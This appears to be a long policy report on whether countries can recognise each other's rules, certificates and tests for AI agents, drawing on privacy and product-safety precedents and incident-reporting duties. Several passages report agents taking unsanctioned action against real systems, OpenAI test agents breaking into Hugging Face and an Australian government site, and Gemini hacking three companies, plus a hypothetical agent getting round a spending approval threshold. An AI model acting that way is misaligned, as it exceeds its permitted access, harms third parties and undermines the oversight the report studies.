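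Illinois offers developers more, but on stricter conditions. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer that follows a designated federal standard can count as complying with the whole Act, including its requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, both of which become compulsory in 2028. But the federal standard must match Illinois law on incident reports, catastrophic risk management and audits. A federal rule that covered only incident reports could be useful in California and New York but would not qualify in Illinois.

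The audit condition may be the hardest to meet. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. A federal scheme that let developers pay auditors a bonus for a clean report would presumably not meet this condition. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would be difficult to argue that it "requires" audits, as a scheme must under the Illinois clause.

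No state is known to have designated a federal standard. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step and noted that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework. The Illinois agency "shall" designate qualifying standards, while the agencies in the other two states "may" do so. Illinois's duty has little effect as long as no standard qualifies.

The new office responsible for New York's law made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

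The clauses may help protect a state's law even before anyone invokes them. Federal law can override a conflicting state law even if Congress has not expressly said so. Morrison Foerster suggests that a court may be less likely to find such a conflict if the state already lets companies follow an equivalent federal rule. This gives states a reason to write these clauses apart from saving companies paperwork.

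The main weakness is that three agencies must each decide what "substantially equivalent" means. They have broad discretion and could reach different conclusions about the same federal rule. They must also keep checking whether the rule still qualifies. California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer meets their conditions, which ends the developer's right to rely on that standard. Illinois must update the guidance on its website, but its clause does not specify what happens to a developer that has already chosen the federal standard.

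None of the three clauses covers foreign rules, so California could not designate an EU or Singaporean reporting rule, however strict. The clauses also apply only to developers of the largest models, which Illinois defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They could save the US developer from filing a duplicate incident report, but they do not cover the Singapore firm's spending limit.

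### An Illinois bill that would rely on an EU code

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would recognise a European rule. As introduced, it would protect developers from liability if one of their models caused a disaster, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to result from certain weapons, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would not protect a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

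To qualify, a developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report that meet the bill's requirements, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. But a developer that had already written a substantially similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The existing code covers models that use tools, so Illinois would be relying on rules that address agents fairly directly.

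Under the bill, a developer could choose an agreement with a federal agency to test its models instead of the EU code. It would then have to certify this to the state's attorney general, but a developer that chose the EU code would face no such requirement. People in Illinois could then lose their claim to damages because a company had only promised to follow a code that Illinois neither wrote nor enforces. The enacted clauses on federal standards avoid this problem by making every breach a violation of state law.

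### Extending CBPR to AI

Baker proposes using an existing international scheme to certify companies' AI practices. Under the proposal of May 2026, the Global CBPR Forum would add "modular annexes" to its privacy requirements, on four subjects:

- where training data comes from and who is accountable for it
- transparency in proportion to the risk
- security from development to retirement
- effective redress for people affected by automated decisions

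Baker gives the example of a financial company that uses AI to assess borrowers in several CBPR countries. An accountability agent, the body that certifies companies under CBPR, would examine the company's general controls once, for both the privacy certificate and the AI certificate. It would also check where the training data came from, how the company assessed the model's risks, and whether a rejected borrower could have a human review the decision. Other countries' certification bodies could then accept the result through a "reciprocity mechanism", though local law would still apply.

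The company would probably save some work, since both assessments would need much of the same documentation. But the certificate would be portable only through the reciprocity mechanism, and Baker does not explain how that would work or what would persuade a government to join. Few governments give even the existing privacy certificate legal effect.

The four annexes were also designed for systems that make decisions about people, and they leave out most of the controls that matter for agents: identity, limits on tools, approval before acting, logs of actions and a means of stopping the agent. The security annex might cover some of these, depending on how the Forum wrote it. A borrower can appeal against a refused loan, but redress is a poor substitute for approval when an agent has already spent a shopper's money on the wrong product.

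Baker considers it an advantage that the annexes would not turn CBPR into a set of technical standards. This would make the annexes easier to agree on and easier for existing accountability agents to assess. But an assessor could then approve the Singapore firm's complaints procedure without checking whether the agent can spend €500. An annex on agents would need technical tests, and bodies used to reading privacy policies might have to hire a laboratory to run them.

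The DIFC, Dubai's financial zone, already has a certification framework for AI systems. It supports compliance with the zone's Regulation 10, which concerns personal data processed by autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Baker offers the framework's section on human review and redress as a model for the proposed annex. Baker also says the DIFC will add the relevant CBPR requirements that take effect in April 2027.

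Once that happens, a company in the zone could presumably use some of the same evidence for its privacy certificate and its AI certificate. The two schemes would then work together within the zone, but this would not oblige Singapore or Japan to accept an AI certificate from Dubai. The framework is also limited because it starts from data protection, and an agent that deletes a company's production database may do enormous damage without misusing anyone's personal data.

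### ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks by which an organisation controls its work with AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. Because the standard is the same everywhere, a German customer can understand a Singaporean supplier's certificate without studying Singaporean law.

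A regulator does not have to accept an ISO certificate. Under the AI Act, the certificate does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the law. Compliance with a standard creates that presumption only if the EU has adopted the standard as a harmonised standard and published a reference to it.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that regulators could require compliance with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk systems. For lower-risk systems or those in fast-moving fields, they would let companies depart from a standard if the companies explained why. They also warn that a badly designed requirement can lead companies to adapt their behaviour strategically without making anything safer.

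The same paper objects to relying on management certificates. ISO 27001, the older standard for information security, covers a company's processes, but a regulator of AI also needs to know how the product behaves. This difference matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to the same request or fail on one that nobody tried during certification. The objection also applies to ISO/IEC 42001. The Singapore firm might have an excellent procedure for reviewing new tools and still approve the instalment tool that lets its agent get round the €200 threshold.

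Others object to how ISO standards are made. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, where participants spoke anonymously. Some complained that small organisations and civil society groups struggle to take part in ISO's work. Participants also disagreed about whether technical standards should include human rights requirements. One thought this would politicise the standards and make agreement between countries harder, while another view was that standards must take account of human rights and constitutional law.

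The meeting also discussed maps that show where frameworks overlap. For example, a map could match a national framework with ISO/IEC 42001, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and NIST's risk management framework, so that a company could see which documents it can reuse. Such maps are a cheap way to reduce duplicated work, and governments can make them without changing any law. But publishing a map does not commit an authority to accept the documents.

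### Foreign laboratories under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need an assessment from a notified body, an organisation approved by a member state, before they can go on sale. Article 39 allows bodies from outside the EU to do these assessments if the EU has an agreement with their home country. The foreign bodies must meet the requirements for European notified bodies, such as independence from the companies they assess, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

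Under such an agreement, the laboratory in Singapore would assess systems against EU requirements, much as laboratories do under the EU–US agreement on telecoms equipment. The article has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's preamble the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. No known agreement covers AI Act assessments. There has been little urgency, because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet.

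Even with an agreement, Article 39 would be of little use for most agents. The pram agent probably needs no conformity assessment, and in most of the Act's high-risk areas, including recruitment and lending, the provider assesses its own system. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A Singaporean laboratory might therefore one day certify an agent in a hospital device for the European market, but its tests of a shopping or recruitment agent would have no official status there.

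The German authority could still read the laboratory's report and give it some weight, because Article 39 concerns only the formal task of a notified body. But the firm could not require it to do so, and another member state's authority might ask for new tests.

### Test results in China and Singapore

China's policy could be wider, because item 12 of the Opinions, which mentions mutual recognition of test and certification results, concerns agents in general. If China made such arrangements with other countries, they could cover the behaviour tests and permission limits that Article 39 mostly does not cover.

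At present this is only an aim. For example, a German laboratory that tested the agent on a phone could not use item 12 to make China's industry ministry accept its report. A recognition arrangement would need at least a partner government, a list of accepted tests and a procedure for approving laboratories.

Approving laboratories could be the hardest part. Each side would have to trust that the other's laboratories were independent of the companies they tested and, where state bodies were involved, of the government's industrial policy. A dispute over who could assess European laboratories contributed to the failure of the EU–US annex on electrical safety.

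Singapore has begun with the laboratories that test AI systems. Tanner and colleagues describe a programme that matches companies with independent testers who examine a specific concern, such as an AI system inventing facts or discriminating between job applicants. Demand was strong enough that Singapore added an accreditation programme for the testers. Accreditation would give the German authority some reason to believe that the laboratory in the pram example was competent. The authority would still have to decide whether the laboratory had run the right tests. This is a serious question because joint exercises by national AI institutes found that results can change with the language and from one attempt to the next.

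Participants in the April meeting listed common terms, benchmarks and assessment procedures as the building blocks of mutual recognition. They thought countries differed mainly in language and infrastructure, and much less in their goals. Similar goals are encouraging but may not be enough, since European and American regulators' annex failed even though both sides wanted to prevent electric shocks.

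### Labels that travel with a model

Wasi and colleagues propose a common format for the evidence. A developer would attach a "nutrition label" to each AI model, a file that other organisations' software can read. The label would identify the model, its version and the companies responsible, and describe its intended use, training data, performance and known weaknesses. It would also report measures of bias and energy consumption, and give the model's status under different legal frameworks, for example whether it is high-risk under the AI Act.

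One example is a label for a model that helps decide which hospital patients to treat first. The label includes a warning that nobody has validated the model for children, and a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87. This ratio compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. It would be 0.87 if, say, the model gave priority to 50% of one group and 43.5% of the other. If one country required at least 0.8 and another at least 0.9, the model would pass in the first and fail in the second. Both countries' authorities could use the same label without changing their laws.

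Labels of this kind would make evidence easier to compare without requiring a treaty. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It spread after a US executive order and later purchasing rules required suppliers to provide it. Governments could similarly ask for labels when they buy AI systems. This might work quickly for companies that sell to governments, but it would put less pressure on makers of consumer shopping agents.

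A label, like any signed credential, could have a valid signature and still be false. The proposal therefore provides for independent auditors who could repeat the evaluation with the same data. To repeat an agent's evaluation, they would also need the same tools and settings.

Developers might also learn to improve the numbers on the label without reducing the risk. Wasi and colleagues would require developers to explain why they chose each measure, allow auditors to spot-check the live system, and revoke certificates when the system's performance no longer matched the label. These precautions are sensible, but they require paid auditors with continuing access. If every country sent its own auditors, much of the saving from a reusable label could disappear.

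The paper answers two further criticisms. Standards may become outdated before companies adopt them, so it proposes a stable core that changes every few years and extensions that can change faster. Small companies may also struggle with the cost, but the paper replies that dealing with many incompatible national rules already costs them more in relative terms. This reply holds only if authorities accept the label in place of their own paperwork, because otherwise small companies have one more document to produce.

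The proposed label also suits agents poorly because it describes a model and its intended use in much more detail than the permissions of a particular deployment. It can cover security weaknesses and human oversight, but its standard measures are bias, energy use and the origin of data. A German shop could not learn from these how much the pram agent can spend, which version of the payment tool it uses or whom to call to stop it. The format allows extensions, so an agent label could include this information, but the Singapore firm would have to supply it because the US developer does not have it.

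### Shared reports without recognition

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has produced a common disclosure format, in which companies voluntarily answer questions about how they identify and manage risks from advanced AI. The OECD publishes their answers. A government can use these to compare companies, but it does not have to treat the answers as compliance with its own law.

Tanner and colleagues describe the framework as a reference point to which governments can connect other rules, including the AI Act's transparency duties. A company might then prepare the information once and use it in several places. Participants in the April meeting warned against naming too many frameworks as reference points, since companies would soon have to compare dozens of documents again.

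The drawback is that companies describe themselves. A developer can leave out an embarrassing result or stop taking part, and the participants acknowledged that voluntary frameworks depend on companies continuing to share information. Such a report could help the German authority decide what to ask the US developer, but it would be weak evidence that any particular safety control works.

Reports about model developers also do not cover the companies that turn models into agents. Participants discussed extending reporting to these companies, and one suggested that governments agree on steps for controlling agents, such as listing high-risk actions that an agent may not take. The list could differ between countries. Software would enforce the restrictions as the agent worked and produce a record that an auditor could check.

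In the pram example, such a record might show that the payment service held a €350 purchase until the shopper approved it. This would be better evidence than a general statement that the firm takes oversight seriously. But the record would also reveal what the shopper bought, when and for how much, so the countries involved would need to agree on who could see it.

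## What do the privacy precedents predict for AI agents?

There is no known case of one country formally accepting another's evidence about an AI agent, so any forecast has to rely on what happened with privacy and products. The argument from those precedents has four steps:

1. Agents give governments much the same problem as flows of personal data. Both cross borders without passing through customs, national laws differ, companies can choose where to locate, and the evidence a regulator needs is often abroad.
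2. Governments dealt with the earlier problem by recognising countries, companies or test results, and the results of each method are now fairly well documented.
3. Governments and companies are proposing the same methods for agents.
4. The methods should therefore have similar results for agents.

The conclusion follows only if the causes of the earlier results also apply to agents. Adequacy decisions are slow because the Commission has to judge a whole legal system, including its intelligence agencies, and nothing about agents would make that quicker. CBPR stayed small, probably because few governments gave its certificates legal effect, but governments could choose differently for agents. Countries accepted each other's product tests where they shared standards and the product stayed the same, but neither condition holds for most agents.

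The officials making the decisions will often be the same, too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models, and identifies 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. About four in five existed before they took on that role, and fifteen are data protection authorities. Officials who have spent years on data transfer rules will probably bring the same habits to rules on AI agents.

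### Data leaves a country, but agents arrive

Transfer rules bind exporters that the regulator can reach. The German authority, for example, needs no foreign help to stop the dental practice in Hamburg from sending data abroad. But the Singapore firm behind the pram agent affects people in Germany from outside the country, and a German fine may be hard to collect if the firm has no office or bank account in the EU.

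This probably also makes recognition less valuable for AI agents than for data transfers. An adequacy decision removes an obstacle to transfers, which is why foreign governments want one. CEPA, a think tank, notes that countries adopted European-style privacy laws partly to keep data flowing with Europe. But the pram agent probably needs no official assessment before it shops for Germans, so the firm would gain little if Germany recognized Singapore's tests. Singapore therefore has less reason to change its rules to get that recognition.

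A host country can create such an obstacle. For example, the AI Act will require a conformity assessment from December 2027 before an agent for sorting CVs goes on sale. A host country can also regulate someone within its reach, such as the bank that makes the payment or the company that uses the agent. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, of which 43 apply to organisations that use a system and 40 to those that provide it. If German banks had to refuse payments from agents without an accepted credential, the banks would have the exporter's role and the privacy precedent would fit much better. It would still not fit an agent that writes code or sends messages but makes no payments.

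Regulators sometimes act directly against a foreign company. South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese financial technology company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal data that had gone to China unlawfully, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But such an order is likely to work only if the company has something to lose in the regulator's country.

### Agents change faster than laws

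An adequacy decision can last for years because privacy laws change slowly. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If that continued for the four years allowed between adequacy reviews, capacity would grow more than a hundredfold at the slower rate and about four-thousandfold at the faster one. Rules that were adequate for an agent that compares prams might have to cover agents that run whole businesses by the next review.

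This is a smaller problem for findings about institutions than for findings about tests. A regulator's power to order a company to switch off its agent doesn't become outdated when the model improves. Recognition of a country's law on agents could therefore last longer than recognition of any particular test, as long as the law doesn't describe the technology in too much detail.

### Agent safety has no list as old as privacy's

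Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and the OECD agreed on eight privacy principles in 1980. Officials comparing two privacy laws today know what to look for, such as a right to see one's own data. Agent safety has no similarly long-established list of principles. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points out that privacy regulation could build on policies from before the digital age, whereas AI brings more fundamental uncertainty about what the risks are.

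Existing AI rules often cover the same subjects but don't agree on what to require. According to Schwab and colleagues, most provisions that require a safety test don't state what counts as passing. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system are especially important for agents, but only four provisions include them, three from New South Wales, Australia, and one from India.

Even precise rules can differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. South Korea's threshold for its comparable class is 10<sup>26</sup>, and a model must also meet two other conditions. The provider of a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore normally have extra duties in the EU, but the model would fall outside the Korean class.

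An agreed list would help, but perhaps less than hoped, because decades of shared principles did not make privacy laws compatible. Countries may also agree on a list for agents sooner than they did for privacy, since the Chinese and Singaporean guidance already overlaps.

### Some harms cannot wait for a court

Privacy law relies heavily on redress, which lets people complain, correct their data and go to court. This is a poor remedy if an agent opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant or empties thousands of bank accounts overnight. Agents have already acted against real targets by accident. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In another case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

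An agent's mistake can be easier to undo than a privacy breach. A shopper can return the wrong pram, but nobody can reliably recall a leaked medical file. For agents that could cause physical or large-scale harm, though, the host country needs prompt reports of incidents and a way to suspend recognition within hours. The product agreements are a better model for this than adequacy or CBPR, because authorities can remove a single laboratory. In eight of the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, so a host country that relied on one of them might learn of an incident from the news.

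### Prediction 1: few, slow and reversible findings about whole countries

This prediction and the three that follow are inferences from the precedents, adjusted for the differences above.

The precedent is the EU's adequacy decisions, which now cover sixteen countries and territories after a quarter of a century. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counts the countries that had such laws by March 2025. Outside the EU's 27 members, only about one in nine of these has an adequacy decision. The two lists do not match exactly, since the United States has a decision but no general privacy law. Two decisions on the United States have also been overturned in court.

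Findings about agents would probably be rarer still, because an authority would have to examine consumer protection, payments and cybersecurity as well as privacy. There is also less law to examine, since ten of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed by Schwab and colleagues have no binding provision of their own in force on general-purpose AI. Even American states, which share a constitution, are not known to have used their clauses for accepting federal AI standards.

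Narrower decisions could come faster. An authority might recognise only another country's supervision of payment agents, much as the EU's adequacy decision for Canada covers only commercial organisations. The prediction would look wrong if, by the end of 2031, one large jurisdiction had recognised ten other countries' general rules on agents and all ten decisions were still in force.

### Prediction 2: company certificates that add to local duties

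Governments will find it easiest to agree on certificates for companies, but the certificates will add to local duties more than they replace them. Under CBPR, ten members agreed on a common certificate, but a certified company must still obey all its domestic law.

This inference is stronger for agents, because a certificate for the Singapore firm gives little information about what its agent can spend. A host country that cares about the spending limit will keep its own requirement. Many countries also have hardly any legal duties that the certificate could replace. Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation provisions, of which only six are in binding law.

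Private demand could make agent certificates more popular than CBPR certificates. A card network might refuse agents from uncertified providers. Financial supervisors could also increase demand. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, and institutions that ignore such guidance risk losing their licences. A supplier would save a lot of work if fifty banks accepted the same certificate, even if no law mentioned it.

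It would count against the prediction if, by the end of 2031, five or more governments let a foreign company certificate fully replace a legal duty on agent providers, and thousands of companies had obtained it for that reason.

### Prediction 3: test results travel first where standards are shared

Authorities will accept foreign test results first for systems that change little and for which countries share standards. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States came into use for telecoms equipment but never for medical devices, which the two sides checked differently.

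Controls outside the model are therefore the most likely candidates for agents, while tests of behaviour should come last. Common standards are only beginning to appear. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 meeting welcomed the approval of a first European standard from the committee that supports the AI Act.

The precedent is less reliable for agents because tests of them can be easier to repeat. An American inspector who doubts a report on an Irish medicine factory has to fly to Ireland, whereas a German laboratory with access to the agent could rerun an automated test overnight. Regulators might therefore learn to trust one another's laboratories in much less than the 19 years they needed for medicine factories. But recognition of foreign tests is also less valuable to a country that can easily run its own. Recognition would save the most on tests that need human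 judges.

The prediction would fail if authorities routinely accepted foreign behaviour tests of frequently updated agents before they accepted foreign tests of fixed controls.

### Prediction 4: recognition breaks over state power

Recognition will break down over state power and national security more often than over what companies do. The precedent is the two Schrems rulings, which were mainly about American surveillance.

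An agent gives a foreign state more to exploit than a database does. It may hold a user's emails, files and means of payment, and the provider's home government might order the provider to reveal information the agent holds or to change what the agent does. Governments also increasingly treat the underlying models as a security matter. Tanner and colleagues describe a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified process for designating certain frontier models. The order also created a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days' access before release.

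There is good reason to doubt this prediction. People are much more likely to notice an AI agent emptying their account than an intelligence agency reading their data, so company failures may cause more disputes over agents than they did over privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU.

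The precedent is also narrow, because both rulings concerned the same country and began with the same complainant. The electrical safety annex failed for another reason, a dispute over who could approve laboratories. The prediction would look wrong if most of the first five withdrawals of recognition followed misconduct by companies, such as false test reports or concealed incidents.

### Could one market's rules spread by themselves?

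All four predictions assume that national rules will stay different. The main rival prediction is that companies and governments everywhere will adopt the rules of one large market, leaving little need for recognition. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. As Crum explains, it happens partly because companies can't easily leave the EU market and find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make separate versions. Before the AI Act became law, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forecast that parts of it would spread to both foreign law and company practice.

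Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes four ways EU rules can have influence abroad. The rules can apply directly to foreign companies, foreign parliaments can copy them, companies can adopt them voluntarily, and international agreements or standards can include them. The evidence for each differs considerably.

Other countries have copied much of EU privacy law. Greenleaf told MLex, a news service on regulation, that the GDPR is generally the most important influence on new privacy laws, though the parts countries copy vary widely. IAPP sees its influence in the laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. Of those five, only Brazil has an adequacy decision. Copying has brought privacy laws closer together, but because Thailand has no adequacy decision, a company in Bangkok still needs another legal basis to receive data from Berlin.

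The evidence is mixed on whether companies extend GDPR protections worldwide. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly for about two years around the GDPR's start. Most American services gave Europeans more protection than Americans, and only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Davis et al. found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. The two results may be compatible, because a single policy can contain a section that applies only to Europeans. Neither supports the idea that every company automatically adopts a strict law as its global standard.

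So far, the AI Act has had less influence on foreign law than the GDPR. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators of the Act and noted that South Korea borrowed its language of risk but not its heavy checks before launch. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had adopted the Act's high-risk category, but that none had adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would require AI providers to assess their systems, but none had become law by the end of July 2026. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) suggests that competition over technology has reversed the Brussels Effect. That seems too strong, because parliaments are still debating such bills and, according to CEPA, Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law.

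Some companies outside the EU cite the EU AI Act, but not many. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on the Thomson Reuters Foundation's study of 2,973 companies. Although 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, only 13% of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and only 53% of those cited the Act. These percentages imply that fewer than 100 non-EU companies cited it, about 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe, where the Act applies to them anyway. Citing the Act also doesn't mean that a company has the controls that matter for agents. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

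*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers still use the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only the French company Mistral expressly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. A privacy policy is not an obvious place to discuss product safety, so these policies are weak evidence about how companies build their systems. All these findings are also early, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

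How far the Act spreads will depend on how easily companies can make separate versions. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a provider can sell the same model everywhere and write the full documentation only for Europe, which costs little. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that has signed the code will find it cheaper to follow it worldwide.

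Both views could be right about different parts of an agent. The US developer has good reason to train its model only once, but the Singapore firm can change a setting to give German shoppers a €200 approval threshold and shoppers elsewhere a higher one. EU rules on models may therefore spread further than EU rules on what an agent may do without asking. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* reports growing evidence that technology firms are willing to withhold services from Europeans or offer them a worse version.

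Crum expects governments to watch one another's experiments and copy selectively, with the EU as one influence among several. This prediction fits the evidence better than predictions of a global EU standard or of no EU influence. Such copying would make rules more alike and recognition somewhat easier, but an authority would still have to decide whether to trust a foreign laboratory. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* that market forces alone will not produce interoperability, because established companies want to protect their closed systems.

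### What US–China rivalry changes

The privacy precedents mostly come from disputes between allies. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts these disputes with current tensions over data, which often arise from serious international conflicts. In December 2024, for instance, the United States issued a rule restricting bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to six "countries of concern", including China.

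Governments are forming separate groups around AI as well. Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the EU. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Neither group is yet a recognition scheme. Participants in the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents, and some doubted that either group had much to offer.

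Rivalry would make findings about whole countries even rarer between the two camps, but might speed them up within each. Allies could recognise one another to show solidarity before anyone had looked closely at their regulators. Such decisions would be easy to announce but might not survive a court case or a change of government.

Company certificates could split the same way. China is not a member of the Global CBPR Forum, so an agent certificate from the forum would probably have little value there. A provider selling in both China and the forum's member countries might also need a Chinese certificate, which would add even more to its duties than the CBPR precedent suggests.

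Countries could recognise each other's test results for telecoms equipment because they shared standards, and a split in standards for AI agents would remove that condition. Laboratories on each side could test accurately and still produce results that the other side could not use. Both sides might still accept basic technical checks, such as whether a signature on a credential is valid, because each could repeat the checks without having to trust the other.

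Rivalry between states supports the prediction about state power most directly, but it also makes the prediction harder to test. If the EU never recognises Chinese evidence about agents, there will be no agreement that could later break down, and the only sign of conflict will be a refusal to negotiate. These conflicts can also arise between allies. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many Pax Silica signatories sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

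A shared danger could still lead the United States and China to cooperate on narrow subjects. Participants in the July meeting suggested cooperation on incidents involving openly released models, and Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections. But the participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific issues such as these incidents.

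Countries that deal with both sides will have the hardest choices. Tanner and colleagues note that some firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. If the Singapore firm switched to a Chinese model, the pram agent could keep the same payment service and €200 limit. The German authority would have no technical reason to reject the earlier test of that limit, but it might refuse to rely on any evidence about the model.

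## Where do differences between national rules weaken oversight?

Regulators of AI agents are weakest when they depend on someone abroad to report an incident, hand over logs or pay a fine. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency that runs the site. European privacy authorities have fined the American company Clearview AI roughly €100 million, and journalists who looked into the fines in 2025 found that it had paid nothing. Differences between national rules explain only part of this weakness, since the authorities that fined Clearview were all applying the GDPR.

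### One fault and several companies

Suppose that in February 2027 the Singapore firm adds the instalment tool to its purchasing agent. When a shop's website is slow, the agent treats its order as failed and orders again. It never asks the shopper, because each instalment is below €200. Over one weekend it makes 1,200 unwanted purchases: 500 for people in Germany, 300 in France, 250 in California and 150 in New York. The purchases average €300 each and total €360,000.

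The Singapore firm could blame the US developer, whose model failed to recognise a repeated order. The developer could reply that the firm chose the payment tool and should have capped total spending. Both could blame the tool's supplier. Each may be partly right, but the authorities best placed to question them are in different countries, and the AI Act puts few duties on the maker of an agent that buys prams.

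Liability law also fits AI agents badly. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the main American hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. When an agent acts by itself, there is no obvious person to charge. A legal non-profit is nevertheless suing OpenAI under California's computer crime law, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

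Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori says a court would then have to decide whether it is enough for the company to say it did not want the accident, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent it.

International law gives the shoppers little help. According to Just Security, states arguably have to take care that agents developed on their territory do not harm people elsewhere. But states are not automatically responsible for what a private company's agent does, and companies' human rights commitments are voluntary.

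Responsibility was already split in one real case, between Google and an outside laboratory that was testing its model Gemini. Gemini hacked three companies during the test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, so neither Google nor the laboratory had a clear federal duty to report this one.

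### Who would have to report the purchases?

The EU, California and New York all have incident-reporting rules that might apply to the purchasing agent if the US model is capable enough and its developer large enough. None of them clearly covers the 1,200 purchases.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Do the purchases count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models | US developer, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Probably not |
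| EU, high-risk systems | System's provider, to the authority of the country where it happened | At most 15 days; less for the gravest incidents | No |
| California | US developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York | US developer, to the state's AI office | 72 hours | No |

Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The voluntary code of practice adds exact deadlines. After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

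The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers four kinds of result:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The pram example involves no deaths and no disruption to critical infrastructure such as a power station. The lost money might count as harm to property, but under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, it matters how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A €300 purchase that the shopper can return would be a minor and reversible loss. A lawyer could still argue that the agent infringed data protection law by sending addresses to shops without the shoppers' permission, so the answer in the table is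 "probably". The developer could also argue in its defence that the fault lay in the Singapore firm's payment tool.

A shopping agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

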